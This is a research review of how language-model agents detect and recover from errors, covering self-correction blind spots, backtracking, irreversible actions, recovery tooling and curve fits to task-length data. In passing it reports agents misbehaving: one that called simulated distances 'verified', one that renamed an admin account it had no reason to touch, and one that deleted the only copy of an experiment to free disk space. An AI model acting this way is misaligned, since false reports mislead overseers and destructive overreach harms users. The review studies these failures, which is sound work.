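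Higher accuracy after a second look doesn't always mean that the model found and fixed its mistakes. On a multiple-choice exam of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues also did not compare the second look with a vote over several attempts, so a second look may be a poor use of the extra computing even where it helps.

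### The blind spot for one's own errors

A model might miss a mistake because it does not know better, or because it never uses what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appeared in the user's message: the user asked for 1 + 1 and said that the answer was 3. In the other, Tsui wrote the same error into the model's own answer and let the model carry on from there. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own copy, it has the knowledge and isn't applying it. Tsui measured the gap as

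blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Tsui tested 14 openly available models without reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off, on three sets of errors. The easiest set used trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second had mistakes added to solutions of school maths problems, and the third had real mistakes from model-written solutions to harder problems. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of questions the models answered correctly despite the error.

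| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School maths | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's own answer | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's own answer, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The models varied widely on school maths, where Mistral Small recovered from 1% of the errors in its own answer and Qwen2.5-72B from 58%. Two proprietary models that Tsui could test in the same way also had the blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors when they came from the user but only 42.7% when they were in its own answer, and its blind spot averaged 41.4% across the three sets.

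Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes their failure to use it to training data. In several popular collections of example answers for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no word like "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of this second kind cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were not about maths, yet the fine-tuned model got better at correcting maths errors, which suggests it had learned a general habit of correction.

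Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. The clearest comparison is within one model, Qwen3-14B, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. On average, it recovered from 12% of the errors in its own answer with the mode off and 84% with it on. If every error in a long task were like Tsui's, this increase in r would let the model complete tasks more than five times as long.

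These were mostly errors that the model had not made itself, and a model's own errors are much harder for it to catch. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Catching that share would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by 4% to 12%, far less than fivefold. Tsui describes these figures as a lower bound on the errors a model has the knowledge to catch, and stronger models might do better. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because a model usually knows enough to reject a mistake it would not have made, while its own mistake may come from something it doesn't know.

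Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors in models' written reasoning. A range of open models corrected them in the same answer, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment. Some of these models had no training in long reasoning, and the researchers suggest that such training strengthens a tendency models already have. Like Tsui, they found that ordinary models can correct such errors, but their models did so more readily.

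In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, tool output or a stored memory. They counted a correction only when the model named the claim and rejected it. Across 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 trials per condition, the best label raised the correction rate by 17 to 93 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations.

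Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% when the arithmetic came from the user instead. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected it 77% of the time in its own reasoning, and its gain when the source changed was not significant. This matches the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models.

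Part of this gain comes from showing the model where the error is, since the added copy contains only the wrong claim. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B by marking off the copy with brackets or tags that did not say where it came from. This accounted for part of the gain, and the label accounted for the rest. They also cite a 2024 study by Gladys Tyen and others, which found that models could correct an error if told where it was but could not find it themselves. An agent doing real work isn't told which of its claims are wrong, so relabelling would help only if something else had already found the mistake.

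The models often still reached the right final answer, because they worked it out again without mentioning the wrong claim. That is enough for a maths problem, where only the final answer counts. It is riskier in a long task, because a wrong claim left in the notes can mislead the agent later.

### Whether backtracking does the correcting

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length often backtrack in their written reasoning. They write "wait" or "that is wrong", drop a line of argument and start another. These passages may show the model correcting itself, but they could also be a stylistic habit that accompanies the correction, or a sign that the model is stuck.

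Counts of phrases that suggest self-correction are poor evidence of whether a model corrects its mistakes. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts a fixed list of expressions, including "hmm", "actually" and "rather than". The paper calls this a surface measure because nobody had yet compared the counts with human judgements of which passages were real revisions, and uses it only to compare experimental conditions.

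Studies disagree on whether models are more accurate when they change direction while reasoning. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such changes are infrequent and generally go with lower accuracy, and that moments of sudden insight, strictly defined, are vanishingly rare. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. The model backtracked on 32% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 34% higher than on the rest. The paper counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. In 72% of the backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording, compared with 25% expected by chance. Only 52% of the backtracks ended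 on the right answer.

Both comparisons can mislead unless they allow for difficulty, because models may backtrack more on hard problems. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones:

| | Right when it backtracks | Right when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Hard problems | 24 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| All problems | 34 of 70 (49%) | 93 of 130 (72%) |

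Here the model does better with backtracking on both kinds of problem but looks much worse with it overall. Backtracking can also look more helpful than it is. If a model reconsiders only when it has a good alternative, backtracking will correlate with high accuracy even if the model would have reached the better answer without it.

The timing of corrections also seems to matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from a US mathematics competition. It concludes that isolated early repairs are often compatible with success, while clusters of late reversals are more likely to mark diminishing returns. Repairs that tend to cause further repairs would produce late clusters, but a problem that is too hard for the model would produce a similar pattern.

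The strongest evidence that backtracking helps models correct their mistakes comes from Tsui's experiment, which tested the same models with and without an added "Wait". They recovered from 18% of the school maths errors in their own answers without the word and from 80% with it. But Tsui placed the word right after a known mistake, so the models did not have to find the mistake themselves. The test also included no right answers, so it could not show how often reconsidering makes a right answer wrong. When Kumar and colleagues asked a model that had not been trained to self-correct to look for mistakes in every answer, it spoiled 30% of the right ones.

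A model can also correct itself without visible backtracking, as the latent reasoning model did and as Chen and colleagues' models did when they recomputed the right answer without saying so. Reasoning models with small blind spots also differ in how they react to an error. After the real model errors in Tsui's test, QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 77% of the time. Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode most often began with "Therefore", though a correction could still follow later.

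A more direct test would be to block a model's spontaneous backtracking. Researchers could cut off the model's reasoning just before it reverses, then have it continue many times, allowing the reversal in some runs and preventing it in others. If accuracy fell when they prevented it, the backtracking was helping the model reach correct answers. They would also need to run the test on problems where the model was already on the right track, to measure how often backtracking spoils a good answer.

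## How agents recover after a wrong action

A model that writes a wrong sum while reasoning can redo it and carry on, but when an agent deletes a file or messages the wrong person, the effect remains even if the agent later realises its mistake.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent damaged more than its own work. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Using an administrator account, it opened the user administration page and renamed that account "Alex Turner", then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

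To recover from a mistake like this, an agent has to detect and locate it, undo the damage or make up for it, and then resume the task.

### A software task that went wrong

Zhuang and colleagues, whose AgentRewind system returns an agent and its files to an earlier point, compared three ways of handling errors on one software task. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the part of Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, that reads the FITS image format. It then had to generate a catalogue of images that included six deliberately malformed test files. These had to stay unchanged so that the repaired library would still reject them. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images.

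The agent first had to notice the damage, since a program that follows its settings does not normally report an error. The task comes from MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments that Zhuang and colleagues built, in which the agent learns of a problem when it submits its work. A checking program then describes the first requirement the work fails to meet, but not the command responsible. The agent had to trace the reported failure in its files back to a setting it had chosen earlier.

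In the first run, the agent carried on and tried to undo the damage by making new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents did not match the originals, and the run ended with nine of the ten requirements met.

In the second run, the agent restarted the task after each failed submission, with notes on its earlier attempts. Each restart restored the six files but discarded the finished repairs. The agent restarted 26 times and never got everything right. Some attempts damaged the files again, and others left out a changelog entry or part of a required record. Restarting loses most of the benefit of recovery because the agent still has to get through every step in a single attempt.

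With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the generator, then went back to the point just before it. The agent had already repaired the library by that point, so it kept those repairs, and it had a note describing what the wrong setting had done. It ran the generator again with the right setting and met all ten requirements. Zhuang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed. Copying the six files before running the generator would also have solved the problem and taken only one extra step.

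### Mistakes that stay hidden

A mistake that an agent discovers late takes more work to fix because the agent has built on it in the meantime. In every MettleBench task, later files must include values that earlier stages produced, such as counts or checksums, so an agent that corrects an early stage late in the task has to regenerate those files too.

Agents often discover their mistakes late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every run. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive mistake by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which no successful recovery followed, but only by about step 16 had half shown any outward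 sign of trouble. By these medians, the chance to recover ended about four steps before the trouble was visible. However, any failed run must contain a point after which it did not recover, so a more capable agent might still have saved some of these runs.

Agents also often fail to act on evidence of their mistakes. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. In one run, for example, an agent whose job was to check the answer noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents changed course in 34 of the 95 runs but never fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop.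 Because the sample contains only failed runs, it makes agents' recovery look worse than it is.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, avoided that bias by including successful runs. They collected 2,518 runs by several families of models on software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis, and had people mark the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never detected the mistake.

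Feedback from the environment made a large difference to whether agents recovered. Software-engineering agents mostly failed to notice their own mistakes but often recovered anyway, because this feedback revealed the errors they had missed. Command-line agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but they stayed stuck without such feedback.

The visible problem is often not the original one. Rahman and colleagues found that the most common mistakes were invalid actions, but most of those resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. Finding the original mistake is hard even with the whole run available. The researchers asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in finished runs. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on command-line work. People agreed with one another much more often, so the task was reasonably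 clear.

Agents are also worse at judging their own actions than someone else's. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 968 conversations in which an assistant used software tools. Twelve models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They did much worse when they had to find and repair mistakes in their own earlier tool use than when they diagnosed a conversation between others. Models show the same weakness with errors in their written reasoning. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) had already described most language models as struggling to recover from errors in tool calls.

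### Actions that cannot be undone

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) divides the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An agent can reverse a change to a file if it has kept a copy. It can compensate for a mistaken payment with a refund, though the account will still show both transactions. It can neither reverse nor compensate for the exposure of a password that strangers have already read.

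The order in which an agent works can determine whether its actions are reversible. In one MettleBench task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from the history of a code repository and recover teammates' unfinished work from deleted branches. The unfinished work survives only as old saved versions that no branch points to, and removing the passwords means discarding such versions. The agent therefore has to recover the work first, because removing the passwords first destroys it permanently.

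An agent can do lasting damage and still complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved because the build succeeded. Any measure based only on the final result, including most success rates used to estimate time horizons, can miss such damage.

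Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether its action took effect. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, the customer pays twice.

Sah and colleagues tested this kind of failure on 12 tasks involving systems such as payments, databases and cloud services. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. To separate the ability to recover from the ability to do the task, they measured recovery only where the agent had succeeded in the normal run. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In those cases, they recovered from the lost reply 46.7% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, which repeats a failed request up to three times, caused a duplicate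 effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs.

Stronger models did not recover more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in about 80% of normal runs, but with the simplest method they recovered only 21.1% and 21.9% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the two Llama models. Twelve tasks are too few to rank the models reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from about 3% to 44%. The rule of repeating failed requests is part of the software around the model, so the results reflect that rule at least as much as the models' judgement.

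The timing of the fault mattered more. When the fault occurred before the request had any effect, repeating the request worked 78.4% of the time for the two stronger models, because there was nothing to duplicate. On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues could also interrupt an action partway through, and in those cases repeating the request never worked. A method that checked the system's state before retrying recovered 25.9% of the time, but all of its recoveries came from one cloud task, where the check found that the new service already existed. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked the version-control program Git, and checking did not help because the method had no way to remove the file.

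The network caused these faults, so the rates cannot be used as the probability r that an agent recovers from its own mistake. But they show that r is an average over very different kinds of failure and depends on how common each kind is.

### Gains from the model and gains from the software

An agent's model runs inside software, often called a harness, that passes the model's requests to tools and decides what happens when a request fails. *The Horizon Gap* lists how to divide credit between the model and the harness as an open measurement problem. The studies covered here change one part at a time, so the effects of the two can be roughly compared.

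| Change | What changed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaces GPT-5.4 mini | Model | MettleBench tasks solved | 33.7% | 62.2% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 can return to earlier states | Software | MettleBench tasks solved | 62.2% | 87.8% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 can return to earlier states | Software | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved | 78.7% | 83.1% | Zhuang and colleagues |
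| A small verifier picks the best of several runs | Software | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | 81.8% | 90.2% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Services ignore duplicate requests | Software | Recovery from lost replies | 21.5% | 97.2% | Sah and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B trains on recovering from errors | Model | Score on two tool-use benchmarks | 39.6 | 45.4 | *ReflectPO* |

On MettleBench, being able to return to an earlier state helped GPT-5.4 almost as much as replacing the mini model with the full one, but the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was much smaller. MettleBench tasks deliberately include ordinary operations that the tools cannot reverse, and its checking program reports errors to the agent after each submission. AgentRewind depends on such outside checks to show that a run has stalled. It restores only the files in the agent's working directory, so it could not have repaired the renamed chat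 account.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had failed the same requirement five times in a row and continued each from an identical copy of the stuck state. The agent finished 8% of them when it worked forward from that state, and 30% when it could return to an exact copy of any earlier state.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the system rewound the agent's context but left the files as they were, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, below the 62.2% of an agent that never rewound. The rewound agent remembers an earlier version of the files and acts on that outdated memory. Removing the notes about the failed attempt lowered the success rate to 51.2%, also below that of an agent that never rewound.

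Scout, the small verifier in the table, instead picks the attempt that looks best after the agent has tried a task several times. Rahman and colleagues trained this four-billion-parameter model on their labelled runs. The method is a form of redundancy, like voting, and it needs a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. It would not work for paying a bill, because the agent would make a payment on every attempt.

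The largest gain came from services that ignore duplicate requests. Each request carries a key that identifies it, and the service acts only once on any key. The two stronger models recovered from lost replies 33.2% of the time when only some services supported keys, and 97.2% of the time, with no duplicate effects, when all of them did. This change cut the share of unrecovered faults from 79% to 3% without any improvement in the models. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid responses from the companies hosting the models, before the agent had called any tool. However, keys solve only one kind of failure, and agent developers do not control most of the services their agents use. Wang and colleagues add that a model writes each request afresh, so a repeated request may differ from the original and carry a different key.

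Wang and colleagues also estimated what share of the mistakes in their failed runs different controls could have caught. An independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored might have caught 74%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting might have caught 43%. Claude made these estimates from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

Software can cause failures too. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of those runs, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and the collection mostly labeled a different agent as the cause of the failure.

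General-purpose harnesses seem to matter less for recovery than specific additions such as AgentRewind and duplicate-proof services, which help by making mistakes less harmful. Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended on the task and the feedback, not on the agent framework running the model. Sah and colleagues compared two frameworks and found recovery rates within about half a percentage point of each other.

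### Training a model to recover

*ReflectPO* uses reinforcement learning to try to make the model itself better at recovering. The model attempts each training task several times. The training software looks for points where attempts that began identically went on to different results, or where an attempt looped. It restores the environment to such a point, and a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The model being trained continues from there, and its actions earn more credit the better the new attempt ends compared with the old one. The training update leaves out the hint so that the model learns to make the correction without one.

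In one example, a user asked for a spending limit of 20,000 Chinese yuan. The model converted this to 2,857.14 US dollars but set the limit to 20,000 dollars. On its next step, it noticed the mistake in its reasoning and corrected the limit. The mistake was easy to repair because a new limit replaces the old one.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two tool-use benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 33.2 to 36.6. Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, raised the 8B model's score to 41.3. Almost half of the four-point difference between the two methods came from a better way of crediting individual actions, and the rest came from practising recovery.

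The model's recovery rate improved much less than its score. Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but barely changed the 18.7% share of them that it repaired, and ReflectPO raised that share by 2.5 percentage points more. An increase in the recovery rate from about 19% to 21% lengthens the tasks an agent can finish by about 3%. So even training aimed at recovery helped mostly in other ways, such as by making errors rarer. Both models are small, and a similar method might do more for a larger one.

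### Putting the measured rates into the formula

If every unrepaired error is fatal, the chance of failure at each step (the hazard rate) is e(1 − r), where e is the share of steps with an error and r is the share of errors the agent repairs. The Qwen3-8B data can test this because e and r come from the same runs. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, found errors in 19.5% of steps, and r was 18.7%. That gives a hazard rate of 15.8%, so the model should finish only about half of the tasks that take four steps.

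The formula overstates how often these errors cause failure. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, 96% of runs contained at least one error, and Qwen3-8B repaired all of its errors in only 3.4% of those runs. About 7% of all runs therefore ended with no unrepaired error, yet the model scored 33.6%. If the two sets of runs are comparable, more than three-quarters of the successful runs contained an error that the judge considered unrepaired. Many of these errors must have been harmless, so e in the formula has to be the rate of errors that would make the task fail if left unrepaired.

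Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake is closer to that. Their 30.5% is the share of runs that survived all of their mistakes, though, so the chance of surviving any one mistake must be higher. Suppose that separate mistakes arise at a steady rate, and that each is repaired or fatal independently of the others. If a run contains one separate mistake on average, 30.5% implies an r of about 0.42. If it contains two, r is about 0.54. (The labelled runs contained about 2.8 mistakes each, but many of those followed from an earlier one.) With r in this range, an agent can finish tasks about twice as long as it could without recovery. An agent with an r of 0.5 that completes 200-step tasks half the time must therefore make a separate, potentially fatal mistake only about once in 145 steps. By this estimate, agents manage long tasks today mainly because they rarely make serious mistakes.

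Mistakes also come in clusters, which makes it easy to put the wrong e into the formula. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps that follow a correct one and 60% of steps that follow a wrong one. Its average error rate is then 11%, and the formula for independent errors gives it a 2% chance of completing 33 steps without a mistake. Its true chance is 18%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. So e should be the rate at which new clusters begin, which is 5% in this example, and r should be the chance of recovering from a whole cluster. Some of the clustering may also come from tasks the agent could not do at all, where it would get almost every step wrong.

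Even with the right rates, the formula predicts the wrong timing. Agents in Zhao and colleagues' study succeeded in 34% of runs, which averaged about 35 steps. A constant risk of about 3% per step would produce this success rate, and half of the decisive mistakes in failed runs would then happen by step 13. In the study, half had happened by step 7. The two figures would agree if the tasks needed only about 19 steps and the agents spent the rest floundering, which is possible, since Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-step task to eighty. Otherwise, the risk is concentrated near the start, when an agent interprets the task and chooses an approach. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error also came early, at a median of 18% of the way through. If most fatal mistakes are made early, doubling a task's length adds less risk than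 the formula predicts, and an agent would gain more from checking its plan before acting than from spreading the same number of checks evenly over the task.

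## Whether recovery improves gradually from one model to the next

The fourth premise of the argument about long tasks is that agents become able to repair their mistakes within a short span of AI progress. The argument therefore depends on how the recovery probability r changes from one generation of models to the next, not just on whether agents can repair some mistakes.

Suppose testers gave four successive models the same set of mistakes to repair. If recovery improved gradually, the share repaired might go from 50% to 65%, 76% and 83%, with each model leaving 30% fewer mistakes unrepaired than the last. The length of task they could finish would grow by a factor of about 1.4 each time. If recovery improved suddenly, the share might go from 50% to 52%, 55% and then 97%. Task length would grow by about a tenth from the first model to the third, then fifteenfold with the fourth.

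Almost no studies have directly tested whether recovery improves gradually from one model to the next. Most of the evidence comes from how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, on the theory that they should fall more slowly for agents that recover well from errors.

### A curve that lets risk change

Statisticians who study how long machines or patients survive often use the Weibull curve, which allows risk to change with age. Applied to agents, it gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

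exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale parameter λ stretches the whole curve, so an agent with twice the λ has the same success rate on tasks twice as long. The shape parameter k sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, which is the half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025. The hazard falls over the task when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the length already covered doubles, and at k = 0.37 it drops by about 35%.

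The curve is easier to read in terms of the 50% horizon h, where it becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k). Agents with the same horizon but different values of k do very differently on other lengths:

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

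Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's results in January and reran the analysis in February when METR released new data. He had been thinking about a puzzle in cancer research. Whales have a thousand times as many cells as people but do not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger models become more resistant to failure on long tasks in the same way.

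Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for the people METR had timed. It clustered between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and was about 0.37 for people. The scale parameter, λ, improved greatly from older models to newer ones, but k showed no correlation with model size. By the February update, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had a λ similar to people's but still had a higher k. He took this to suggest that people correct their errors better, if the Weibull curve is the right one. On his reading, developers have been cutting the risk of failure by the same factor at every point in a task, without changing how much that risk falls as the work proceeds.

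In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up his constant-hazard model in response. He was convinced because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a special case with one. He put the typical value of k for agents at about 0.6 and found little change in it over the years.

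As the table shows, for a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes at k = 1, but only about 12 seconds at k = 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, and that the data do not show which is right. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

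A falling k would make horizons grow faster, though. Halving the hazard at every point multiplies the 50% horizon by 2^(1/k), which is 2 at k = 1, 3.2 at k = 0.6 and 6.5 at k = 0.37. If agents' k fell towards the human value while developers kept cutting errors at the same pace, horizons would double more and more often. Hamilton's estimates show no such fall so far.

### What k does and does not measure

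Repairing a steady share of mistakes lowers the hazard without changing the shape of the curve, so the improvement appears entirely in λ. Models could therefore have become much better at recovery over the years without any change in k, and people's lower k does not by itself show that they repair a larger share of their mistakes. Only recovery that improves during the task, or errors that become rarer as it goes on, would lower k.

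METR's data also cannot show whether risk changes within a task, because they record whether each attempt passed but not when it went wrong. Hamilton's falling hazard comes from comparing different tasks, some ten minutes long and some ten hours long. The best evidence from within runs comes from Zhao and colleagues, who labelled failed runs and found that the decisive mistakes tended to come early. That fits a falling hazard but does not prove one.

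Hamilton says that length and difficulty are nearly the same thing in these data. If long tasks also had harder steps, the hazard would seem to rise with length and k would come out higher. If tasks of quite different lengths were about equally hard, as Fithian found for tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, the curve would be flat over that range and k would come out lower.

Mixing easy tasks with hard ones also makes a constant hazard look like a falling one, and it lowers k substantially. An agent with a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest has a 50% horizon of about 1.9 hours over the whole set. At eight times that length, it succeeds 3.8% of the time. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.75, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models. If the half-lives are one hour and 16 hours, k is about 0.44.

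METR's tasks probably vary that much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis that gives each task its own difficulty, finds that a sizable proportion of tasks are as hard for models as tasks that take people about 22 times as long. Some of that spread comes from errors in the recorded lengths. METR estimates that 80% of its timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths its staff estimated without timing anyone fall within a factor of four. These errors also flatten the curve. If half of the tasks labelled as four hours really take two hours and the other half take eight, an agent with a one-hour half-life and a constant hazard will succeed on 13% of them, compared with 6% if the labels were right.

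Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR also pools people of different abilities into one curve, whereas each model gets its own. In the pooled data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give about 6%. If the hazard stays constant during each task, some tasks are four times as hard as others, and half of the people have half-lives four times as long as the rest, then k comes out at about 0.64 for people and 0.75 for the model, with no difference in how they recover from errors. The gap Hamilton found is larger, but a wider spread of abilities could account for it.

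In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explains that it left failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the work. The human success rates still include those failures. If they are about as common on short tasks as on long ones, they lower the short end of the human curve and make it look flatter.

Finally, the Weibull curve may not be the right one. Hamilton compared it with METR's logistic curve for 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. His overall test slightly favoured the logistic curve. He still thinks the Weibull curve is the more natural account of how agents fail, and Ord slightly favours it for a similar reason, but neither claims that the data show which curve is right. The two curves are nearly the same around the 50% horizon, where most of the evidence is.

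### Learning during a task

More specifically, people's success might fall off more slowly because they get better at a job while doing it. In a comment on METR's first results, the essayist Gwern observed that people do not seem to stop making progress the way models do. A person who can't do something in four hours may well do it in 48. Someone who gets a step wrong early in a job often gets it right nearly every time after a few repetitions.

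Gwern's explanation is that people learn while they work. A language model's weights stay frozen during a task, so it can use what has happened only by rereading it in its context. On this view, an agent searches through possible moves with fixed skill and blind spots, and its success falls steeply once a task exceeds that skill. Gwern predicted that a model whose weights kept updating during a task would lose reliability more slowly, because it would notice its errors, stop repeating them and keep track of what it had already done. Another commenter expected horizons to grow faster once developers gave agents better memory.

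If this is right, k should stay roughly the same through many generations of frozen models, then fall when developers find a way for models to learn on the job. The argument about long tasks also predicts a sudden change, but here the cause would be continual learning, and better checking of mistakes would be only one of its results.

METR's human curve only weakly supports the idea. Gwern is talking about one person who gets more time on one task, while METR's curve compares various people's success on short tasks with their success on other, longer tasks. The data do not show anyone getting better at a task by spending longer on it.

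Models with frozen weights may also learn something within a run. *When to Intervene?* tracked 1,403 errors made by computer-using agents. Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. In 79.4% of the same-type cases where both recoveries could be timed, the later one took no more steps than the earlier one.

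An agent that learned from its first mistake would produce this pattern, but so would errors that are easy to fix. The comparison includes only cases in which the agent had already fixed the earlier error, and a type of error that is easy to fix once will usually be easy to fix again. A fairer test would compare the first and second occurrences of each type of error, including first occurrences that the agent failed to fix.

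### Looking for a flatter curve

Lifland thought that agents' success curves had probably not begun to flatten yet, but he said in his AXRP interview that "eventually we'll see the logistic slope flattening", in combination with better results on the longest tasks. He reasoned that people are not perfect at long jobs either, so an AI that was better than people at keeping a long job on track should pull further ahead of them as tasks lengthened. He also thought that skills such as correcting errors and planning help at many steps of a long task at once, so going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five.

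The ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is a simple measure of flatness, because a flatter curve puts the two further apart. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* worked it out for a series of models:

| Model | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.5 |
| o3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 |

The commenter saw no consistent trend before Claude Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that OpenAI's models showed a slight flattening, significant at about the 4% level on a one-sided test, but conceded that the trend across all companies was not significant until Opus 4.5.

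Opus 4.5 seemed to show the change Lifland had described. Each doubling of task length cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 44% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 33% for Opus 4.5 and 32% for METR's human workers. Ord had therefore expected Hamilton's fit to give Opus a k close to that of humans. Instead, its k was close to other agents' and its λ was close to humans'. This puzzled Ord, who suspected there is too little data on any one model.

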